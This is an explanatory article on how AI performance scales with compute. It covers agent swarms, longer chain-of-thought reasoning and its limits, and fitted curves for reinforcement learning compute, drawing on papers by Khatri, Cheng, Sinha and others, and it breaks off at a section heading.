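
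### Several agents working together

The agents in a swarm can divide a task and share what they find, instead of only repeating each other's attempts. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* treats this as a new form of inference scaling and cites OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and rewarding them for reaching objectives together. Dividing the task can also work around the context window's limit, since each agent needs to hold only its own part.

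A success by 10,000 agents, however, doesn't show how much the extra agents helped unless there are also results for 1,000 and 100 agents on the same problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the experiments so far show very poor returns. He says more agents finish a large batch of problems sooner, but their success on harder problems rises by less and less and may stop rising. He counts these among the strongest diminishing returns he has found anywhere in AI. He also says that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the limit may depend on how far a problem can be divided. Divisibility seems important, because a search through a thousand possible constructions for a counterexample divides easily, while a proof in which each step depends on the one before doesn't.

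Ord has suggested that swarms might catch up once a single agent's reasoning outgrows its context window. Most published curves for the chain of thought stop well short of that length, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Past it, the model has to compact its earlier reasoning into a summary, and he guesses that the curve would continue with a slightly lower slope. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens each would avoid compacting their own work. But they couldn't read each other's work in full without exceeding their context windows, so they would have to exchange summaries, which may be no better than one agent continuing from its own summary. Ord has no data on this and calls it "tricky to nail down".

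The AISI results bear on part of the guess. Those models compacted their text at 130,000 tokens, far below a million, and were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. Compaction evidently doesn't end the gains, but the curve could still bend there, because the team didn't compare slopes before and after it.

### More effort, or a bigger task?

Models now use far more inference compute per task than they did in 2024, partly because the tasks are bigger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes this from using more compute on a task of fixed size. Compute that grows in proportion to the size of the task is not a sign of diminishing returns, just as a person paid by the hour costs ten times as much for a job that takes ten times as long.

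He proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. He expects the model's cost to grow at first much as a person's does, doubling when the task is twice as long. Past some length, which differs between models, the model needs more and more compute for each further gain. On this view, only gains that come from raising the fraction count as inference scaling. If a new model handles tasks four times as long at the same fraction of human cost, the improvement came from something other than inference scaling, and developers can repeat it without making the model too expensive to use.

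Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on a great deal of extra compute. He illustrated the argument with invented curves, so it provides a way to interpret data but not evidence for his suspicion. The AISI study provides a little evidence. On tasks that a model could solve, newer models used fewer output tokens than older ones on four of six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. This counts against the idea that progress comes mainly from greater effort on the same tasks. But using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make newer models cheaper to run, since they may use more compute per token, and the study didn't measure how long people would take to do the tasks.

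Toby Ord has asked whether a model gets as much from ten times the tokens as a person gets from ten times as long to work. If a task's length is the time people need for it, then a person given ten times as long can do a task about ten times as long, almost by definition. For a model past its bend, Greenblatt gives the example of needing eight times the compute to double the length of task it can handle, which he thinks is plausible where answers are easy to check. At that rate, ten times the compute lets the model handle tasks only about 2.2 times as long.

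Both comparisons may make models look better than they are, because benchmark tasks are clearly specified. In ordinary engineering work, people spend much of their time working out what the task is, using unwritten knowledge of the users and the organisation. A model without that knowledge may try many more wrong approaches as the task grows, and its cost would then exceed the person's at a much smaller task size than benchmarks suggest.

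Ord's case against relying on inference is also about cost. In his discussion thread with Tremlett, he says his doubts are about exploding costs, which may not show up in a benchmark that ignores cost. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Ord wouldn't be surprised if those lengths kept rising partly because of greater spending on inference. In a February 2026 comment in the same thread, he adds that exponential growth in inputs may be hiding fundamental weaknesses in the learning algorithms.

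This is compatible with Greenblatt's distinction. If models mostly work on tasks where their costs rise in proportion to a person's, they remain just as competitive as tasks get longer. They become less competitive if they mostly work past the bend, where their costs rise faster than a person's. At eight times the compute per doubling, a task 16 times as long needs 4,096 times the compute, and the model's cost relative to a person's rises 256-fold. The disagreement is therefore about where the bend lies and how fast new models move it towards longer tasks. Resolving it requires the human cost of the same tasks, which curves that plot scores against tokens don't show.

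## Why does longer step-by-step reasoning help, and where does it stop helping?

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in the text at once, but it can use only what the layer below has computed. One pass through a 60-layer model therefore takes 60 steps in sequence, whether the question is easy or hard. Making the model wider increases the work done at each step without adding steps.

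Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, which can build on it from the bottom layer upwards. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore lets a 60-layer model take up to 60,000 steps in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit of a chain of thought to these extra sequential steps. The content of the tokens matters too. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, one for each token it would have needed to solve the problem. This gave it more passes but no intermediate results to build on, and it did no better than when it answered directly.

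### An example: rearranging five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A to E, and someone has a list of instructions for rearranging them. Swapping the first two cups turns ABCDE into BACDE. Moving the last cup to the front then gives EBACD, and swapping the second and third gives EABCD. Each instruction is a permutation, and anyone who writes down the new order after each one can follow a list of any length, because no step is harder than the one before. A model can do the same in a chain of thought. To answer in a single pass, it has to work out the combined effect of the whole list within its fixed number of layers.

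A model could save steps by combining the instructions in pairs. A thousand instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Ten rounds might fit into 60 layers, but longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no network of practical size can avoid this growth. If they're right, a model of any fixed depth will fail on a long enough list.

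Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities. When the models wrote out the partial results, they solved it. The team also tested whether written steps help only because they give a model more to learn from. They trained models to predict the partial results but didn't let them read those results back as input, and the models still failed. The same extra training did let shallow models add moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7 without a chain of thought, but that task is easy to do in parallel.

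### What the theory proves, and what it assumes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer of fixed depth gains from chains of different lengths. Finite-state machines appear in one row of the table. They read their input one symbol at a time and store only their current state, which is one of a fixed number of possibilities, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups.

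| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cup problem |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of n |

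Li and colleagues reach a similar result by treating the problem as a circuit of simple logic gates. A transformer can evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output.

These results suggest why the return on longer reasoning differs so much between tasks. The number of tokens for the cup problem grows in proportion to the length of the list, so ten times as many tokens are enough for a list ten times as long. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links uses a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input size. Ten times as many tokens are therefore enough for a network only about 3.2 times as large.

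The proofs of what a transformer can't do without a chain of thought depend on unproved but widely believed conjectures about the power of shallow circuits. To prove what it can do with one, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention (the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones) and a slightly non-standard way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both papers are about what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may never find.

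*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that many important problems, including reasoning and the simulation of physical systems, require more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. In the paper's Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so extra helpers don't speed things up, even if both puzzles take the same total work.

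Their definition of an "inherently serial" problem is stricter than Li and colleagues'. They count a problem as parallel if a network of reasonable width can solve it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is parallel by this definition, because ten rounds are enough for a thousand instructions. A better example of a serial problem is predicting where colliding billiard balls will be after a long time. Nobody has found a general way to skip the intermediate collisions, or proved that none exists.

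Liu and colleagues think mathematical question answering is probably also serial, because a solution resembles a circuit in which each operation needs the results of earlier ones. They acknowledge that their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice or give a good enough approximation. A competition problem is a single case with a fairly short solution, so the theory can't predict how much a longer chain of thought will raise a benchmark score.

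### Mistakes add up

A longer chain also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find H, the number of steps a model can complete with a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

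For a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time | Gain in accuracy over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | – |
| 99% | about 69 | 9 points |
| 99.9% | about 690 | 0.9 points |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | 0.09 points |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above and allows a task ten times as long. The last two improvements would hardly show on a test made of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short questions can make progress on long tasks look slower than it is.

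The researchers tested this with a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. When models answered directly, nearly all of them got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

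Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the team edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long, error-free history, but past errors still made them less accurate. Past errors didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped.

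The team also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested could handle more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

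All of these models date from 2025, and the task is artificial. A model that loses track of the sum gets no signal that anything is wrong, whereas an agent working on software can run its code, see it fail and go back. Errors limit the length of a chain much more when the model can't detect and repair them. This may explain why newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens in the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tests.

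### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, they told the model something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. When it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. It often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details.

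In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

With five distracting statements in the fruit question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on shorter answers to 30% on longer ones, but only when the researchers sampled five answers per question and compared them by length. Longer reasoning may not have caused that drop. As the s1 experiments suggested, an answer may be long because the model has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead set a reasoning budget in the prompt, R1's drop disappeared, but Claude Opus 4 still got worse. Although Claude's drop was smaller, it is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

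Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such failures, and they found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. So overthinking does happen, but their results don't show how common it is. The models in the Security Institute's tests, some from early 2026, made good answers worse in medical conversations but not in software repairs. Overthinking therefore probably does the most harm when a model can't identify which of its answers is better.

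### Running out of context, and time

The theorems assume that a model can consult everything it has written. In practice, software has to shorten or discard earlier text once the chain outgrows the context window. This does no harm in some tasks, such as the cup problem, where the model needs only the current order and the remaining instructions. But in a long proof, the model may need an intermediate result from much earlier that a summary has left out.

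*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes a method called Min-Seek for reasoning past the context window limit without retraining. A model normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Min-Seek keeps these results for only a changing selection of past thoughts, which is meant to allow a chain of any length. The experiments used small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Larger models from 2026 can have context windows of a million tokens, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

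Time can limit the length of a reasoning chain even when context doesn't. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes less than two minutes, a million tokens take nearly three hours, and ten million take more than a day. More processors can speed up each token, but the model must finish one token before starting the next. Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that must happen in sequence limits the speed-up from parallel work. If that part is a tenth of the job, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times faster. They therefore want hardware designers to pay more attention to sequential speed.

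Meta's Muse Spark model uses parallel agents to avoid some of this delay. Meta reports that several agents working together did better than a single agent thinking for longer, with a similar waiting time. The group may have used more compute, though, because several agents can generate several times as many tokens as one agent in the same time.

### One long chain or many short ones?

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for a single long chain of reasoning. In one of its problems, a network consists of two separate paths. The model is given the links in random order and one end of a path, and must identify which of two other endpoints is on the same path. The researchers assume that each reasoning step reveals only the neighbours of one point. If each path has 100 links, 99 steps are enough, but with 49 or fewer the model is right exactly half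 the time, so voting among many short chains doesn't help. In tests with reasoning models, voting also didn't help below a minimum chain length.

In a second problem, the path has a series of forks, each with a shorter and a longer route. The theory predicts that if each chain is somewhat too short, the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of forks. A large open reasoning model showed the same general pattern, needing many more chains to make up for a small reduction in length.

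Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains beat majority voting at the same token budget on four mathematics benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues found that voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could perform. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than one chain extended by repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more, and about 47% higher accuracy than a chain forced to an exact length.

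Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers made the chains longer. Aggarwal and Welleck used RL to train a model to control the length of its reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* made the model continue past the point where it would normally have stopped. The model may have little useful left to do by then, while a fresh attempt can take another approach. Fresh attempts can therefore beat a chain extended this way more easily than one from a model that has learned to use the extra length.

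One long chain tends to work better than several short ones when the solution has many dependent steps and the model can carry them out reliably, as in tracing a path. Short chains work better when each is long enough to reach an answer and the main risk is a bad start. This fits the Security Institute's results, in which splitting the budget helped on Humanity's Last Exam but hurt several newer models on FrontierMath.

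Comparisons at equal token budgets also favour long chains, which, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note, use more compute per token.

### Learning to reason in fewer tokens

RL often leads models to reason at greater length without being told to. This happened with R1-Zero, and Mirtaheri and colleagues saw it again when they trained transformers on their network problems. Plain RL puts little direct pressure on a model to be brief, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 2,000 tokens or 20,000.

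Meta added that pressure when it trained Muse Spark, by rewarding correct answers and penalising thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the length of the model's reasoning changed in three stages. At first, the model improved by thinking for longer. Next, the penalty led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Then its solutions grew longer again, and its performance improved further. Meta calls the change a phase transition. Its announcement gives no token counts for the stages.

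A simple formula shows how such a penalty works. Suppose the score follows a log-linear curve, a + b × log₁₀(n), where n is the number of tokens, and training subtracts λ points for each token. The reward is highest when

n = b / (2.3 × λ)

If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in reasoning length, and the penalty is one point per 1,000 tokens, the best length is about 4,300 tokens. Halving the penalty doubles the best length. Early in training, a model whose reasoning is shorter than this gains more from longer reasoning than it loses to the penalty.

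This formula doesn't explain why Muse Spark's reasoning grew again. If the model learned to do the same work in half the tokens, its score would rise by the same amount at every length, and the best length would stay the same. The slope may have become steeper, so that extra tokens raised the score more than before, or the model may have cut its reasoning too far and then recovered. Meta's account is compatible with either explanation.

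Microsoft AI also says it compressed the chains of thought it used after pretraining while preserving performance, which made a typical response cheaper. In both cases, the savings probably come from removing repetition and unnecessary checks, or from doing more steps in each pass. If a problem needs a thousand dependent steps and the model can do at most five in one pass, it still has to write at least 200 useful tokens.

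How short reasoning can get therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down. The limit of six additions in Sinha and colleagues' tests suggests that models could do very little this way in 2025, at least on that task, and that making them larger had not helped much. The theory allows improvement on problems that a model can solve in parallel, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can succeed without its chain of thought. If models could do more without writing out steps, many tasks would need fewer tokens, even if the longest calculations still had to be written out.

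Compression can also change the slope, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, but only if it cuts tokens by different proportions at different scores. Suppose a model scores 50% with 1,000 tokens and 60% with 10,000, a slope of 10 points. If training halves the tokens needed for every score, the model scores about 3 points more at any given length, but the slope is still 10. If the model instead needs 800 tokens for 50% and 4,000 for 60%, the slope rises to about 14 points. If it needs 400 and 8,000, the slope falls to about 8, even though the model uses fewer tokens for both scores.

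Comparing a model at different points in its training would give a misleading measure of this slope. Muse Spark's token use rose, fell and then rose again during training. In the middle stretch, a chart of its scores against token use would make it seem that the model gained nothing from extra tokens, or even did better with fewer, because its training was changing at the same time.

Token counts are also an unreliable way to compare compute across different models. According to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cited by the blog monkfrom.earth, Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete a set of benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked just above it, used 157 million. That is 2.7 times as many tokens, but the difference in compute could be larger or smaller, because neither model's developer has published the number of active parameters.

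## What does ten times more reinforcement learning compute buy?

RL has a much shorter record of scaling curves than pretraining. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied RL scaling outside language in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mainly with networks that learned to play video games. Game scores didn't follow a simple law, so the researchers rated each network by the least compute that a network of any size would need to reach the same score. By that measure, performance grew as a power of model size and of the amount of play. But the measure is an amount of compute, so it can't show how many points ten times more compute adds to a game score.

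The first large systematic study of how language models' performance grows with RL compute came out in October 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for the study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

### One training step

A typical step in that study resembles one in R1-Zero's training. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, and a program gives each answer a reward of +1 if its final result is right and −1 if it is wrong. The software then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to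 its advantage. It applies the same advantage to every token, even those in a mistaken step of an answer whose final result is right.

A single right answer among 16 has an advantage of 1.875, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although writing them took compute. Khatri and colleagues leave such groups out of the update, and they permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. To waste less compute, Microsoft AI has its model first write 16 answers to each problem and continue to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of those 16 are right.

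Generating answers takes most of the processors but a minority of the operations. Without the reference copy that Shen and colleagues counted, generation takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter. Khatri and colleagues assign 64 of their 80 processors to it. If both sets of processors are equally busy and the update uses every token, a generating processor performs about a twelfth as many operations per hour as a training one. Generation is slow because the model writes each answer one token at a time, whereas the update processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. This probably explains much of the gap between R1-Zero's share of chip time and its share of FLOPs.

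Processors also sit idle when generation and training take turns, because one group waits for the other. Khatri and colleagues got better results per GPU-hour with PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generating processors as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer. Some answers then come partly from an outdated version of the model, so the team limits the lag to eight steps.

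### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems from the training set and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They fitted the share of right answers, R, to the compute used so far, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, A − R₀. B sets how abruptly the score rises. The law holds for a fixed model and set of training problems, so A isn't a limit on RL in general.

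To find the slope, let s be the share of the total gain made so far. The law can be rewritten as

s / (1 − s) = (C / Cmid)^B

so the log-odds of s rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Differentiating gives a slope per tenfold increase of

(A − R₀) × B × ln(10) × s × (1 − s)

The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where s is one half and the slope is (A − R₀) × B × ln(10) / 4, or about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀).

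Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. At the midpoint, the slope is 17 points per tenfold increase. With ten times more compute, s is 10/11 and the slope has fallen to 5.7 points, about a third of what it was. Because the slope falls along the way, that tenfold increase adds only 12 points, and the next one adds 2.4. A larger B makes the curve steeper in the middle, but the gains end sooner:

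| Compute | Share of total gain if B = 1 | Share of total gain if B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Cmid | 9% | 1% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | over 99.9% |

The second column of shares uses the value of B that Khatri and colleagues fitted to ScaleRL, their standard recipe. Their other fits for mathematics range from 1.65 to 2.44. When they trained one model on both mathematics and code, B was 2.05 for mathematics and only 1.09 for code, so the code score kept improving over a much wider range of compute.

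The curve may flatten partly because of how advantages work. Suppose the model solves a single problem with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds of success directly. The average push is proportional to p × (1 − p), because a group with few failures offers little contrast. Once p is close to 1, the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so ten times as many steps leave a tenth of the failures, as in the law with B = 1. Many recipes also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which strengthens the push when failures are rare. The failure rate then falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, as with B = 2. Real runs average over thousands of problems and use more elaborate optimizers, so this simple case doesn't predict the fitted values, but it shows how gains can shrink even when training works as intended.

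### Forecasting the second half of a run

The longest run in the study trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest of the run. The fitted curve has a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70.

On this curve, the tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours produces about half of the total gain. Another tenfold increase, to a million GPU-hours, would produce 2% of the total gain, which is less than 1.5 points even if the model had started at zero.

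The forecast was easier than the number of hours suggests. At 50,000 hours the model had already made 93% of its total gain, and doubling the compute brought it to 98%, a rise of 3 points at most. The ceiling has an error margin of about 2 points, which the team estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. In the study's other forecasts, the models had already made about 90% of their gain when the forecast began. The team fitted the repeated runs up to 8,000 hours and continued them to 16,000, and fitted a larger model up to 16,000 hours and continued it to 45,000.

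The S-curve still passed a test that other formulas would have failed. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, drawn through the curve at 10,000 and 50,000 hours, would have predicted a gain from the last doubling more than four times as large. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, put the ceiling at 100%. When the team left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. This is good evidence that the S-curve can be used to tell when a run is nearly finished, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the effect of a tenfold increase in compute from the steep part of the curve.

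### The ceiling depends on the recipe

Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner. For example, computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fits are right, no amount of extra compute would have closed that gap without this change. The added precision matters because the processors that generate text and those that train the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities to weight its updates, which makes it sensitive to the mismatch.

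The nine-point gain from the fix depends on the rest of the recipe, however. When the team removed the fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed. Most other components also made little difference to the ceiling once the rest were in place, though together they made training more efficient and more stable.

A weak training recipe may become unstable before compute has increased tenfold. The baseline method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers had become so long that the software cut them off. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours for the same reason. In both cases, performance began to fall before it reached the ceiling predicted by the fitted curve.

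A developer can also use more compute by making each step larger. Raising the limit on generated text from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lifted ScaleRL's ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. Raising the number of answers per step from 768 to 2,048 had almost the same effect on both. Either change makes a run score lower at first and higher later, so a developer who compares recipes at a small budget can choose the wrong one. With the longer limit, longer reasoning may also account for part of the higher ceiling.

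### Why many papers fit a straight line instead

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most researchers. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits about as well as an S-curve, with one fewer parameter. Several papers from 2026 use the straight line, including the chess study by Shen and colleagues.

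The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Between 20% and 80% of the total gain, the curve and the straight line joining those two points differ by at most 1.7% of that gain. If the total gain is 30 points, the difference is at most half a point, which random variation in test scores would easily hide. This nearly straight section covers a 16-fold increase in compute if B is 1, but only about a fourfold increase if B is 1.92. A paper can therefore report a slope per tenfold increase in compute even if the curve is nearly straight over a smaller range than that.

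Cheng and colleagues tested how far each form extrapolates. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were reliable up to step 350 for mathematics and for the average over five tests, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores moved more erratically.

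Which form predicted better depended on the run. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the run that included code began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its later scores. Both forms had fitted the first 200 steps well, so that fit could not have shown which would better predict later scores.

The fitted slopes, converted here to points per tenfold increase, also depend on what the horizontal axis measures:

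| Test | Mathematics run, GPU-hours | Mathematics run, steps | Mathematics and code run, GPU-hours | Mathematics and code run, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 15.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.5 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 18.8 |

For the same base model, ten times more RL compute adds 3 to 22 points, depending on the test and the training problems. Scores rose faster with compute on all five tests, even the mathematical ones, when the training included coding problems, although with one run of each kind some of the difference could be chance. While its scores on these tests rose, the mathematics run fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

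The slopes per step are 28% to 46% steeper than the slopes per GPU-hour because answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more time. The difference in slopes implies that ten times as many steps took something like 20 to 30 times as many GPU-hours. GPU-hours grew roughly as a power of the number of steps, so a line that is straight when plotted against one remains roughly straight when plotted against the other. A chart plotted against steps can therefore look as regular as one plotted against compute while exaggerating the return on compute.

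The S-curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted also show that an unfinished run gives a poor estimate of its ceiling. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted curve for the mathematics run reaches its midpoint at over a million GPU-hours, but the run used only a few thousand. For the run with code, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps. The two ceilings would be identical if GPU-hours were an exact power of steps, so small irregularities in the data moved the estimate by more than 10 points.

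Cheng and colleagues also derive both forms from a simplified model of RL, in which training first improves the model's ability to carry out its strategies and then only raises the probability of choosing one that works. Both forms closely approximate the score over a narrow range of that probability, with an error that grows with the square of the range. The derivation assumes a single training problem and doesn't justify using either form far outside the fitted range. The team says longer forecasts need separate validation. This is a serious gap because developers make much larger increases in compute than the fitted range covers. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

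### The curves for Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1

Meta and Microsoft AI both report log-linear gains from RL on much larger models, but neither gives a slope.

For Muse Spark, Meta plots pass@1 and pass@16 against the number of RL steps and describes the growth of both as log-linear. These scores are for problems in the training data, so some of the improvement may come from practising those same problems. A second chart shows accuracy also rising on problems the model did not see in training. This is better evidence of a general gain, although Meta describes the growth there only as smooth and predictable and does not call it log-linear.

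Counting steps is a particular problem for Muse Spark. If its reasoning got shorter and then longer again on the training problems, as it did on some tests, steps in the middle of the run used less compute than those before and after. Plotting the scores against compute instead of steps might then turn Meta's straight line into a curve.

Microsoft AI's charts for MAI-Thinking-1 avoid one of these problems because they show scores on public tests, and the team removed problems resembling those tests from its science and coding training data. A model trained on science and mathematics was tested on AIME 2025 and difficult programming problems. A separate model, trained mainly on coding with tools, was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. The company says the log-linear gains continued for thousands of steps. They can't continue much longer on AIME 2025, because the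 finished model already scores 97.0%.

Compute per step changed even more in this case. Microsoft AI limited answers to 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit four times, to 128,000. The model seldom benefits from very long reasoning early in training, so the low initial limit saves compute. Because the limit rises, a late step can use many times as much compute as an early one.

The science and mathematics curve doesn't follow a single model either. When a run collapsed, or when a better base model became available, the team took about a million successful answers from the training so far, fine-tuned a base model on them, and resumed RL from there. This preserved most of the progress, but some of the improvement along the curve could come from better pretraining, which the number of RL steps doesn't measure.

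Continuing such a curve also takes more problems of the right difficulty. Microsoft AI trains only on problems that its model solves between 10% and 80% of the time, so problems become too easy to use as the model improves. Replacing them takes a lot of work. For software repairs, the company started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, narrowed them to 4.87 million with a linked issue description, and obtained about 266,000 working training tasks. Khatri and colleagues instead reused about 53,000 mathematics problems over many passes, which may be one reason their curves level off so soon. A developer who keeps adding harder problems might reach a higher ceiling, but would have to pay for new data as well as ten times more compute.

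## Does reinforcement learning buy half as much per tenfold increase as inference?

Few published RL curves come with an inference curve for the same model on the same test, so most of them can't show which kind of compute improves performance more. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 is an exception. It has two charts of how often the model solved AIME problems on a single attempt, one as compute for RL training increases and the other as compute for working on the problems increases, both with compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI said only that performance improves smoothly with both. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compared the two slopes and concluded that developers need 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

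### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

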